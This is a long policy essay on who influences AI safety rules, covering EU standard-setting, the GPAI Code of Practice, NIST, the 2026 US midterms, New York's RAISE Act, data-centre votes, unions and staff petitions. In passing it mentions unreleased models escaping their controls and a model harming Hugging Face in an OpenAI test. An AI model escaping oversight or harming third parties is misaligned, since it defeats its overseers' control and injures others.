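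California has shown that responding to public comments is practical on a small scale. An expert group advising the state on frontier AI published a draft in March 2025 and received more than 60 responses, mostly from academics, companies and non-profits. The final version, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), summarises the criticisms and explains how the group used them. Ten thousand comments would take longer to read, but many make the same point, and one paragraph on copyright in the AI Action Plan would have answered nearly 9,000 people.

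Requiring officials to respond to comments doesn't make them change their minds. Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules, which found that about two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cited comments they had rejected, apparently to protect themselves in court. Responding is still better than silence, because critics can challenge a weak reason more easily than a missing one.

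Officials can also respond to recommendations without addressing each one. The Australian government took 16 months to reply to the Senate committee and grouped the recommendations by theme. Its chapter on safety covers 12 of them, including the call for a dedicated AI law, but the government doesn't say there which ones it rejects. A stronger duty to respond would make officials list the main proposals they had rejected, with a reason for each, before the decision became final. Australian ministers would then have had to explain why safeguards they proposed in 2024 were no longer needed in 2025.

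## Who is heard when technical standards for AI are written?

Australia's ministers dropped a proposed duty to test high-risk AI systems. The European Union's AI Act makes such a duty law but leaves much of its meaning to technical committees. Article 9 requires the provider of a high-risk system, such as a hiring model, to reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights to an acceptable level. It sets no limit on how many qualified applicants a model may wrongly reject, or on how much worse it may treat women than men. Britain's nuclear regulator dealt with a similar problem by publishing a table of limits. The EU relies on harmonised standards, which are European technical standards. If a product's maker follows them, the product is legally presumed to comply with the law.

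A company can ignore a standard and prove in some other way that its system is lawful. Few probably will, because following the standard is easier and puts the burden of proof on a regulator who disagrees.

A standard may prescribe a process without setting any limit on the result. Corporate Europe Observatory, a Brussels group that tracks corporate lobbying, interviewed Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties for its investigation *Bias baked in* (2025). Shrishak, who took part in writing standards for years, warned that a company could complete every step a standard prescribes for detecting bias and still sell a system that discriminates. Sebastian Hallensleben, who chaired the committee writing the AI standards, agreed that describing a process instead of a result makes the result harder to enforce.

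### From a request to a legal presumption

CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are national standards bodies, write the AI standards in a joint committee called JTC 21.

| Step | Who decides | What an outsider can do |
|---|---|---|
| The European Commission requests a standard | Commission | Accredited consumer, labour, environmental and small-business bodies give their views |
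| Working groups in JTC 21 write a draft | Experts, by consensus | Join, if a national standards body nominates you |
| Public enquiry | National bodies vote on the draft | Comment through your national body |
| JTC 21 answers the comments | The committee | Nothing, unless you belong to it |
| Final vote | National bodies, with votes weighted by population | Nothing, unless you sit on a national committee |
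| Assessment | Commission | Nothing formal |
| Citation in the EU's Official Journal, which creates the presumption | Commission | Ask your government or the European Parliament to object |

An outsider therefore has one guaranteed chance to comment, at the public enquiry, and never votes. A standard passes the weighted vote if at least 55% of the votes cast favour it and the countries in favour have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. Germany, France and Italy have nearly half of the EU's people, so if only EU members' votes counted, their three national bodies could block a standard that the other 24 supported.

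The committees that instruct the national bodies matter more than the public enquiry. A large company can join the committee in every country where it has an office. Shrishak said that if he were Google, he would send his best people to Germany and France, then repeat the message everywhere else. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of France's AI committee and civil society 4%. In Britain, which still takes part in European standardisation, two of the 89 committee members came from civil society. A Microsoft employee led the Irish delegation, and Microsoft's Dublin office hosted a meeting of JTC 21 in February 2024.

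Heads of delegation have to present the position their national committee agreed, so they can't simply vote as their employers wish. But a company with people on seven committees can help write seven of those positions. One anonymous expert described an apparent consensus among experts from seven countries who all turned out to have the same line manager.

### Two counts of the same committee

CEN and CENELEC don't publish a list of who sits on JTC 21, so Corporate Europe Observatory searched LinkedIn and other public material for people who mentioned the committee, and found 143.

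| Whom they represented | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Universities and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Others | 29 | 20% |

The group added the first two rows to conclude that business held 55% of the seats. It saw no reason to expect a bias in who mentions the committee online, but consultants look for clients on LinkedIn and may be more likely than civil servants to advertise their membership. The Commission said there were more than 200 experts. If there were exactly 200, the business share could be anywhere from 39% to 68%, depending on the 57 people missing from the count.

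A later count seems to contradict the first. The European Commission cited it in a February 2026 reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The count comes from a questionnaire that a JTC 21 task group launched in March 2025. According to the results, civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. The results are on a platform that requires a login.

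Both counts could be right. A self-employed consultant might tick "independent" on the questionnaire, while Corporate Europe Observatory counted consultants with business because confidentiality rules allow them not to name their clients. If all 24 consultants were counted as non-business, corporations would have only 38% of the places in the first count. Whether business has a majority therefore depends largely on whom the consultants work for.

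Even an accurate list would reveal little about who writes the standards. An officer of one national AI committee said that about 20 people follow the work and at most five do the writing.

Some of those in charge have asked for more help. In the slides *CEN–CENELEC JTC21 and the EU AI Act Article 10 (Data)*, Davenport, the head of the working group on data and bias, invited people to seek a nomination from their national body or email suggestions. Davenport wrote "help welcomed" next to the part of the draft on how to measure bias. An academic with a good method for measuring discrimination could evidently get a hearing without a company behind her, but a rejected job applicant would first have to learn that the working group existed.

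### A seat without a vote

EU law reserves a place in standardisation for accredited organisations representing small businesses (SBS), consumers (ANEC), the environment (ECOS) and workers (ETUC, the European Trade Union Confederation). They can join the discussions but cannot vote on a draft. CEN's rules also give ANEC, ECOS and ETUC the right to submit a formal opinion on a draft during the public enquiry.

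They take an active part in the drafting. The small-business organisation leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management, quality management and conformity assessment. ANEC has experts in every working group, and ETUC runs the task group on inclusiveness. Other participants include the children's rights group 5Rights and Equinet, a network of public equality bodies. Civil society members told Corporate Europe Observatory that they were improving the protection of fundamental rights in the drafts, though its article doesn't name a clause they changed.

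Participation takes money and time. Experts usually pay for their own travel and hotels, and ETUC's Natalia Giorgi said that attending the meetings while collecting colleagues' feedback was a full-time job. The EU gives ETUC an average of €366,000 a year, ANEC €1.37m and ECOS €833,000 for their work on standards of every kind. The Commission says that EU funding mostly covers these organisations' costs. That may be true of their current spending, but it doesn't show that they can afford to follow everything that matters. ECOS mostly monitors the AI work without joining the technical discussions.

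ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (June 2025) reported that CEN and CENELEC had adopted most of their 11 published AI documents from ISO and IEC, the global standards organisations. The four accredited bodies have no automatic right to attend the global meetings, and attending them as well as the European ones would roughly double their costs.

The categories also leave gaps. If an AI system wrongly stops someone's benefits, that person isn't the system's consumer and may not belong to a union. The law was designed for products such as toys and machines, where the people harmed are usually those who buy or operate them.

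The Commission defends industry's large role on the grounds that companies have most of the expertise needed to turn legal requirements into technical ones and are the main users of the resulting standards. It rejected Corporate Europe Observatory's proposal to apply the conflict-of-interest rules for the Commission's own expert groups, because those rules would exclude any company that provides AI systems. Decisions by consensus are also supposed to protect smaller participants, since a working group can't decide by majority vote alone.

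These are good reasons to include Microsoft engineers in writing the standards. They don't justify letting a consultant hide a client or letting engineers settle how much discrimination is acceptable. According to *Standardised bias?*, standards bodies have no democratic mandate to settle such questions themselves, but if they wait for groups with opposing interests to agree, they may never get an agreement.

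### A dispute over the meaning of "risk"

Large technology companies suffered their clearest defeat in JTC 21 over ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for how organisations manage AI. American companies pushed hard for Europe to use it as the quality management standard under the AI Act, according to an expert who sat on both the international committee and JTC 21. The standard's international editor worked for Microsoft and was also JTC 21's editor for this subject.

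Other experts objected that 42001 deals with an organisation's processes, while the Act deals with products. They also objected that the standard's concept of risk includes risks to the organisation. Suppose a safeguard would stop a hiring model from wrongly rejecting disabled applicants but would cost the company some sales. Under the international definition, the lost sales are also a risk, and the company could weigh them against the applicants' rights. Under the AI Act, only risks to people's health, safety and fundamental rights count.

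The European Commission examined ISO/IEC 42001 and ruled it unsuitable. The European standards committee JTC 21 then went through it line by line, kept what fitted the AI Act, and wrote a separate European standard, EN 18286. The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed the start of that work by more than a year.

The objectors had real influence over a safety measure, since the outcome differed from what the most powerful participants wanted. But they had an unusual ally in the Commission. Its officials attend JTC 21 as observers and can't vote either, but everyone there knows the Commission can refuse to cite the finished standard. A consumer organisation that makes the same objection has no such power behind it.

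### Twenty-three comments in Britain, none in Lithuania

EN 18286 was the first of the AI Act standards to complete the procedure. It describes how providers should set up a quality management system, the internal rules and records that a company uses to keep its products within the law. The public enquiry began in late 2025. As ETUC explained in its December newsletter, anyone in a member country could comment, even without belonging to the national standards body.

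Few members of the public seem to have commented on the draft. BSI's *Artificial intelligence*, the British standards body's page for the draft, lists 23 comments. Lithuania's page, CEN's *prEN 18286* (2025), lists none for an enquiry that ran from 7 November to 4 January. The total across Europe must be higher, because national committees and companies also send comments by other routes. Still, a person who wanted to comment had to find a draft with a forbidding title, register on a national website, and read the draft during an enquiry that spanned Christmas.

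The comments are then handled more rigorously than in most government consultations. CEN's staff compile the comments from every country into one table. JTC 21 then accepts or rejects each comment and has to state its reasons, according to *European comments resolution meeting*, a guide from KAN, a German body that works on safety standards. Colombia and the White House offered no comparable process to the people who commented on their AI plans.

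But the table goes to the committee's members, and CEN and CENELEC's rules say that working documents shouldn't leave the bodies involved, so outsiders can only compare the draft with the final text. NEN (2025), the Dutch standards body, published a draft whose scope covered the "definition, implementation, maintenance and improvement" of a quality management system. The final version, described in CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), omits the word "improvement". Continual improvement is a standard part of ISO's management systems, so the committee may have been cutting back to what the Act requires. Someone may equally have asked for a lighter duty, and the reason is presumably recorded in the table.

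CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* reports that ANEC, a consumer body, contributed from the beginning and argued for clear requirements that protect consumers. This does not show that ANEC changed the standard.

### The complaint about secrecy

Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025 about the secrecy of AI standard-setting. It wanted the public to see the experts' affiliations, the consultants' clients, and the meeting minutes. EU courts have held that harmonised standards are part of EU law and that people must have free access to them.

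The Commission replied that a standard becomes part of EU law only when the Official Journal cites it, so drafts and minutes don't fall under that ruling. It added that releasing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC, which sell their standards. Commission officials can see which national body appointed each expert but not who employs them. CEN and CENELEC said they had already done more than usual, with a public website and a newsletter with about 500 subscribers.

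The Commission's legal distinction may be correct, but it means documents become public only when it is too late to use them to change the text. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, wrote in April 2026 that important questions about access to the minutes and the membership remained open. Her November decision, the European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), found no maladministration. She was satisfied that the Commission reviews the standards properly and is working to involve civil society, but she made several non-binding suggestions for how it could press the standards bodies to be more open.

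### How discrimination left a list and partly returned

The EU handles the most capable general-purpose models differently. Providers can show that they meet their duties by following a Code of Practice. Independent experts, including the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, wrote the Code between autumn 2024 and July 2025. Nearly 1,000 organisations and individuals asked to take part, and an opening consultation drew 430 submissions. Participants could comment on each draft. Model providers also had workshops with the Code's writers that other participants couldn't attend.

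One of the main disputes was over which "systemic risks" every provider of a very capable model would have to assess. These risks come from a model's advanced capabilities and could cause large-scale harm. Discrimination is the clearest example of a risk whose place changed between drafts.

| Version | Treatment of discrimination |
|---|---|
| November 2024 | On the list that every provider must assess |
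| December 2024 | Still on the list, as large-scale illegal discrimination |
| March 2025 | Moved to a second list, for providers to consider if they wish |
| July 2025 (final) | Not on the compulsory list, but providers must look for risks to fundamental rights and assess any they judge to be systemic |

Industry associations pressed for a shorter Code that went no further than the AI Act. When the March draft made several risks to rights and democracy optional, civil society groups objected, and Reporters Without Borders left the talks. Members of the European Parliament who had negotiated the Act also protested to the Commission. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access* argues that big technology firms used their better access to weaken the rules.

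The sequence fits that argument but doesn't prove it. There is a respectable legal case for removing discrimination from the compulsory list, because the Act ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and even a crude hiring model from 2015 could discriminate. The four risks left on the list (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation) fit the definition better.

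The protests probably had some effect, since the final text requires providers to consider fundamental rights, which had been optional. The provider still decides whether a risk it finds is systemic, and if it decides the risk isn't, the Code's further duties don't apply to that risk. An applicant who thinks a widely used model discriminates against people like her can't make the provider assess it.

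The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that the Code also requires each provider to assign four internal responsibilities: overseeing systemic risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the system works.

### Drafting in public at NIST

The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US government agency, has no power to regulate AI companies. Private organisations write most American standards, and NIST contributes research and voluntary guidance. Its best-known guidance on AI is the AI Risk Management Framework of January 2023. To develop it, NIST began with an open request for information, then published a concept paper and two drafts, and held three workshops. It received about 400 sets of comments from more than 240 organisations and posted them online.

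NIST has sometimes also explained what comments changed. In July 2024, it published draft guidelines on preventing the misuse of powerful models. More than 70 experts commented, and NIST released a second draft in January 2025 with a summary of the revisions. The new draft gave more attention to open models and to marginal risk, the same test that commenters urged another US agency to apply in its review of downloadable models. Readers could compare the drafts, the comments and NIST's summary, which nobody outside JTC 21 can do for EN 18286.

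Since March 2025, NIST has been testing what it calls "zero drafts". It collects ideas from anyone who sends them, writes a preliminary standard, and passes it to a private standards organisation to finish. The first subjects were the documentation of models and datasets, and methods for testing AI. This process lets people without a membership or a travel budget contribute before a draft exists. Companies otherwise have an advantage at that stage, because they can offer their internal policies as the first draft. The private organisation can then rewrite the text under its own rules, so the early contributors may have no part in the final decision.

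An open drafting process also gives little protection against a change of government. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its framework. The commenters who had helped write the framework over 18 months had no right to be consulted about the change.

### Missed deadlines and postponed duties

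Europe's AI standards are far behind schedule. According to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), the Commission requested the standards in May 2023 and wanted them by April 2025. CEN and CENELEC missed that deadline and then a second one in August 2025. By October 2026, the Official Journal had cited only EN 18286. The others, including the risk management standard that should explain how to judge an "acceptable" risk, were still in development. The Commission hadn't yet requested any standards for general-purpose models, so the Code of Practice was used in their place, though it created no legal presumption of conformity.

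In 2026, the EU amended the AI Act, partly because companies had complained that they couldn't prepare for duties nobody had defined. The duties for high-risk uses such as hiring and credit scoring will now begin on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. Those for AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices, moved from August 2027 to August 2028. Raposo (2026), who thinks the Act demands too much of companies, says in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* that the changes are more cosmetic than real and that Brussels only gave itself more time.

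For job applicants, the delay means 16 more months without the Act's main protections against a bad hiring model. Some people involved suspected large companies of slowing JTC 21 down to keep the work in the international committees, where the companies are stronger, but offered no proof. Delays can also come from people defending the public's interests, as in the dispute over ISO/IEC 42001. If those people had conceded, Europe might have had its first standard a year earlier, but with the wrong definition of risk.

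Efforts to speed up delayed standards can make it harder for newcomers to take part. In October 2025, CEN and CENELEC decided that a standard could skip the final vote if the national bodies had already approved it at the enquiry stage, and they gave the six most delayed drafts to a small group of experts already active in JTC 21. They also set strict time limits for answering comments. For EN 18286, the period from the start of the enquiry to the close of the final vote was a little over seven months. One non-profit expert told Corporate Europe Observatory that it had taken nine months just to get access to the committee's documents.

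## Do elections, local votes and workplace bargaining change AI safety measures?

Voters can remove a politician, residents can block a building, and workers can strike, whereas someone who comments on a draft standard can't punish the committee for ignoring her. A decision-maker who disagrees with voters, residents or workers may still give way, as Philadelphia did when community leaders endangered its Model Cities grant. But each of these threats works only against certain decision-makers, and many people exposed to AI risk can't make any of these threats.

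### Was AI on the ballot in 2026?

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026. They took 256 House seats to the Republicans' 169 and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided, according to *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a client note from the law firm WilmerHale. Candidates of both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters blame on data centres, and children's use of chatbots. Catastrophic risk came up much less often, although one advertisement in Montana showed the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction.

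*Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), an analysis that the AI newsletter Transformer published just before the election, cites a New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue as the most important for their vote. Fewer than 0.5% named AI or data centres, while 22% named the economy. But in an NBC exit poll cited in *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026), a guide to the campaign groups, 56% of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote.

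Both figures can be right, because a voter can have only one most important issue but several major factors. People also readily agree that something matters when a pollster names it. The exit poll combined AI with data centres, so its result is as ambiguous as the response to the Wall Street Journal's question about a pause.

Even 0.5% of voters could matter in a close race. In a district with 300,000 voters, that is 1,500 people, and if they all switched sides, the margin would change by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point. Politicians seem to think AI sways more voters than that. Technology and AI ranked sixth among topics in Democratic ads, ahead of crime.

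Hashim's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) concludes that AI did not decide people's votes in the 2026 midterms, except in some local races and ballot measures. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the Democrats' victories at least partly to anxiety about AI and technology. But voters were also angry about high prices, the conflict with Iran and corruption, according to Newsroom America's *Democrats Win AI Mandate in Midterms* (2026). Those grievances could also have helped the Democrats, so Hashim's reading is safer.

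### Both sides' money came from AI companies

A common objection to relying on elections is that people vote on other issues, which leaves AI policy to whoever pays for the campaigns. The midterms support the claim about voters, but the evidence on campaign money is odd because the groups that wanted stricter rules spent more.

| Campaign groups | Main sources of money | General election results |
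|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, and OpenAI's president Greg Brockman | Lost three competitive races, won mostly safe seats |
| Public First | Anthropic, which gave $40m to its non-profit arm | Its Democrats won and its Republicans mostly lost |
| Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance | Tech workers, teachers' unions and Democratic donors | Every candidate they opposed lost |

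Gage puts the spending at $27.9m for the industry's side and $44.4m for the groups in the other two rows. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that Leading the Future lost its largest bet, having spent at least $3.2m on Darline Graham, whom her opponent called "Data Center Darline". Hashim counts South Carolina as the only competitive race the network entered, so these scores depend heavily on the definition of competitive.

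Campaign groups can easily inflate their win rates by backing favourites. White (2026) reports in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms, and why they say they didn’t* that all 74 clear or likely favourites backed by the cryptocurrency industry's main campaign group won, but the group won only 10 of 18 competitive races. White had earlier reported in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (2026) that the cryptocurrency and AI industries together lost nine of the first twelve competitive races called.

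The safety groups' victories need the same scepticism. Public First backed candidates of both parties, so its record can roughly separate the effect of its support from that of the Democratic wave. Of the candidates Gage lists, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In one Florida district, the Republican backed by Public First lost to a Democrat backed by Leading the Future. Party predicted the result much better than backing did. The wave could also explain most of the perfect record in the last row of the table, since nearly all the targets were Republicans. It can't explain the defeat of the only Democrat among them, Jimmy Gomez of California.

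Campaign money can influence a politician who fears it could decide her election, even if it doesn't. White thinks the industries' losses have weakened this fear, but Leading the Future still has more than $20m and says it is preparing for 2028. The largest donor on the safety side, Anthropic, is itself a frontier developer. It may sincerely want strict rules, but people exposed to its models have no more control over its donations than over Brockman's. Of the groups in the table, the two that drew on unions and party donors come closest to organising people outside the companies.

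### Three bills before Congress

People who vote for a Democrat aren't choosing whether a regulator should test models or how dangerous a model is allowed to be. The new Congress will have to turn a general demand for action into particular measures. It can start from three bills, which *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares.

| | FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
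|---|---|---|---|
| Who tests the models | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Main power over a release | Government can block dangerous models | Developer needs approval first | Commerce Secretary can block models that seem unacceptably dangerous |
| Most distinctive feature | No binding federal safety standards | A full licensing system | Limits on how fast capabilities grow |
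| Known backing | Rep. Lori Trahan, a Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, a Democrat | Two Democrats and a Republican in the House |

All three proposals would create a regulator in the Commerce Department. The SAFE AI Act would change the most. It would let officials require a set level of human oversight, which could amount to a ban on fully automated AI research. It would also make developers liable when their models do unintended harm to third parties, as happened to Hugging Face in OpenAI's test. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. At the present pace, developers could release several generations of models in that time.

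None of the bills is law, and the SAFE AI Act is still a discussion draft. Any bill that the present Congress doesn't pass lapses in January, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) found that none of the eleven had reached the House floor by mid-September. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, were pressing for a vote on their own bill that month, according to *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026).

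The president can still veto a bill, as Revell points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* (2026). Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each house. By WilmerHale's count, Democrats would need 34 Republicans in the House and 12 in the Senate. They would need five Republican senators to end a filibuster, a delaying tactic that 60 senators can stop. Hashim expects a strong bill to pass early in 2027 and thinks Trump might sign it, because Trump hates losing and the companies are toning down their opposition.

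Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that in June, Trahan and the Republican Jay Obernolte proposed a draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. None of the three December bills would override stronger state laws. The election may have contributed to this change, since a larger majority has less need to compromise. But the Hugging Face breach and the companies' own calls for a slower pace also came between June and December, and nobody can say how much each contributed. So far, the midterms have changed what legislators propose but have not changed any safety measure that a developer must follow.

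### How New York's RAISE Act shrank

State legislatures have got further than Congress on AI. They introduced more than 1,200 AI bills in 2025, according to CFR's *The Coming AI Backlash*, although the White House has pushed to override state rules. New York's RAISE Act, a law on frontier models, shows what can happen to a safety measure after legislators pass it.

The legislature passed the bill in June 2025. It would have barred large developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", meaning at least 100 deaths or serious injuries or $1bn in damage. Transformer's *We're all behind The Curve* mentions an industry campaign to defeat the bill. Governor Kathy Hochul held the bill until December and first proposed replacing most of it with the text of California's weaker law. She and the sponsors then agreed on amendments.

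| | Bill the legislature passed | Law after the governor's amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Releasing a model with an unreasonable risk of critical harm | Forbidden | No such ban |
| Maximum penalty, first violation | $10m | $1m |
| Maximum penalty, later violations | $30m | $3m |
| Deadline for reporting a safety incident | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Dedicated oversight office | None | Created in the state's financial regulator |

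The new office is a gain, and it could make the reporting duties more effective than in the legislature's version. But the ban was the bill's central protection, and without it a company can publish its safety plan, report incidents, and still release the model. Hochul changed the text, and her reasons may have included matching California's rules as well as the lobbying, so this doesn't prove that the industry bought the change.

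Low public attention helps a governor make such changes. A voter who cares mainly about prices won't learn that a bill lost a clause in December, but the companies' lobbyists will have read every draft. The objection about organised money therefore applies more to this stage of lawmaking than to the general election. Voters could still reward the sponsors. Scott Wiener, who wrote California's law, and Alex Bores, who sponsored the RAISE Act, both ran for Congress, as Transformer's *The AI midterms have already begun* reported. Wiener won his seat with Public First's support.

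### A town can refuse a building

Residents won most clearly on data centres. By Gage's count, voters went against the industry in 40 of 41 local measures across ten states, with Harwood, North Dakota, the only exception. Almost 20 of the measures were in Ohio. According to a report by the news outlet Semafor, quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026), Edgewater, Florida, wrote a ban into its city charter, while Perry, Ohio, chose to set financial and operating conditions for large computing companies that want tax breaks.

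These votes do well on the test of influence because the result is on record, goes against what developers wanted, and binds the town. Whether the result holds depends on the courts and on state legislatures, which can usually take powers away from a town.

A city's refusal can change a project without stopping it. In August 2025, the city council of Tucson, Arizona, unanimously refused to bring a proposed data centre called Project Blue inside the city limits, where it would have used city water. Residents had filled the meetings to object to its demand for water and power. The developer kept the site, which lay on county land, and switched to a cooling system that needs much less water. Residents gained a safeguard against one harm they feared, though many had wanted no data centre at all.

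A town can do this because a building needs land, water, power and a permit, and American states let local governments regulate land use. But a model can affect people in a town without using the town's land, water or power, or needing its permit. Someone in Edgewater can use a chatbot that runs in Virginia, and a criminal in another country can use a model to attack Edgewater's water system. The town can stop its own staff from using a model, but it has no practical way to keep the model's effects out, and US courts strike down local rules that burden trade between states too heavily.

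If many places refuse data centres, AI development could slow. Hashim cites a warning from Goldman Sachs that short moratoria might affect about 45% of the planned expansion in US data-centre capacity. A shortage of computers would slow safety tests and harmless uses such as hospital scheduling software along with dangerous training runs, even if it brought the slowdown some people want. The journalist Casey Newton, whose argument Newsroom America summarises, warns that banning data centres doesn't regulate AI, because developers can move them to other states or countries "or even into space". Revell cites analysts who still expected robust spending on AI in 2027.

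### What a German works council can block

In Germany, employees at any workplace with at least five permanent staff can elect a works council. Under the Works Constitution Act, an employer needs the council's agreement before introducing technology that can monitor employees' behaviour or performance. This covers many AI tools, because software that helps a call-centre worker, for example, usually also records what she does.

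If the two sides can't agree, either can take the dispute to a conciliation committee with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair, whose decision binds both. If the employer goes ahead without an agreement, the council can ask a court to stop it. Since 2021, the law has treated outside expertise as necessary when a council has to assess AI, so the council doesn't have to prove that it needs an expert. The employer pays for the expert, whereas Oakland's privacy commissioners had no full-time staff.

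The council's strongest right applies only to systems that can monitor staff, though, and a system can be dangerous without doing that. In January 2024, a labour court in Hamburg refused to stop a company from letting staff use ChatGPT through their own accounts, because the employer couldn't see what they typed and so couldn't use the tool to monitor them. The council's concerns about ChatGPT's other effects weren't enough to persuade the court to block its use.

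Works councils also represent people who already have jobs, whereas a hiring model mostly threatens applicants. German law gives applicants some protection, because an employer needs the council's consent to the guidelines it uses to select staff, even if an AI system draws them up. A council could therefore insist that the model not penalise gaps in employment history, but it has less reason to fight for applicants than for employees, who can vote it out.

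### The clause that screenwriters struck for

The Writers Guild of America, the union of film and television writers, won one of the best-known limits on AI at work. In spring 2023 it asked the studios to agree that AI would not write or rewrite scripts. The studios rejected the proposal and offered annual meetings to discuss technology. About 11,500 writers then went on strike for 148 days.

Under the agreement that ended the strike, AI isn't a writer and its output isn't "literary material". A studio may not require a writer to use AI, and must tell her if it gives her AI-generated text. The most important effect is on pay, because without the clause on literary material, a studio could have generated a poor first draft and paid a writer the lower rewrite rate to improve it. Now the AI draft doesn't reduce her pay or credit, so the studio saves little by generating it.

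The studios' first recorded answer was to offer a consultation, and after the strike they accepted an enforceable rule, which is strong evidence of the writers' influence. It is much harder to establish how many jobs the clause has saved, since studios also cut the number of shows they made after 2022. The writers had also wanted to stop anyone from training AI on their scripts, but the agreement only preserved their right to argue about it later.

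The writers had power because production depends on scripts, whereas a benefit claimant can't strike against the office that scores her. The clause protects writers from their own employers but does nothing about a model's other dangers, because it doesn't restrict what an AI company may build.

### Can AI companies' staff speak for everyone else?

Employees of frontier developers are unusual in that they are hard to replace and know what the models can do. In July 2026, many of them signed *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement that had 1,171 signatories by the end of the month. It asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". ABC11's *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) presented the statement as an appeal to slow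 AI down, but the text is more cautious, since a signatory could want those tools and still think that nobody should use them yet.

The statement is unusual for a workers' petition because its signatories include Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, who already decide what their companies build. Their signatures give the warning weight, but they also show why the statement puts no pressure on management. It contains a request to the US government and no threat of action if a company carries on.

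Company staff have sometimes applied pressure directly. In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, a contract to analyse drone footage for the Pentagon, and some resigned. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it removed that promise in February 2025. The protest easily passes the first three parts of the influence test, but it met the fourth for less than seven years.

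Insiders can speak for outsiders about facts. Only they could have told the public that unreleased models were escaping their controls. But they are less suited to say how much risk other people should accept. Many own shares that could lose value in a slowdown, and researchers who worry about AI takeover may give little thought to families flagged by an algorithm for investigation. Insiders also weren't chosen by anyone outside the companies, and no one outside can replace them.

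A company's later actions can also differ from what its leaders signed. In October, Politico published a draft AI bill that Anthropic had been circulating to lawmakers. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, judged it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and thought it might make a dangerous release legally harder to prevent than it is today. Hashim favours strict rules, and Anthropic might argue that its draft could pass. But someone who relied on the July signatories to represent her would have had no say in the October draft.

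### People with no vote, permit or job to withhold

Most people live in countries without a frontier AI developer. They can't vote for the legislators who might regulate these companies, and they rarely work for them in jobs where their leaving would matter.

In 2021 and 2022, Kenyan workers employed by a contractor labelled descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI, which used the labels to build a filter for toxic text. Many earned less than $2 an hour, and some said the material had traumatised them. The filter was a safeguard for ChatGPT's users, but the workers who helped make it had no say over how safely they could do the work. In 2023, more than 150 people in Nairobi who had done such work for AI and social media companies voted to form a union. A union of this kind has less bargaining power than the screenwriters have, because a company can send the labelling to another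 country.

National governments have more leverage than towns because they can keep a company out of a whole market. Italy had no frontier developer when its data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data in March 2023. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT there and restored it four weeks later, after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a way to object to the use of personal data in training. The regulator obtained these safeguards without any vote on them in Italy.

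Italy is a rich country of nearly 60 million people, and its regulator could rely on privacy law that applies throughout the EU. A developer would lose much less by leaving Kenya, and Kenyans would lose a useful product. Blocking a chatbot also protects people only from the risks of using it themselves. If someone abroad uses the same model to attack a Kenyan hospital, the block does nothing, and the hospital depends on limits set by a company or legislature elsewhere.
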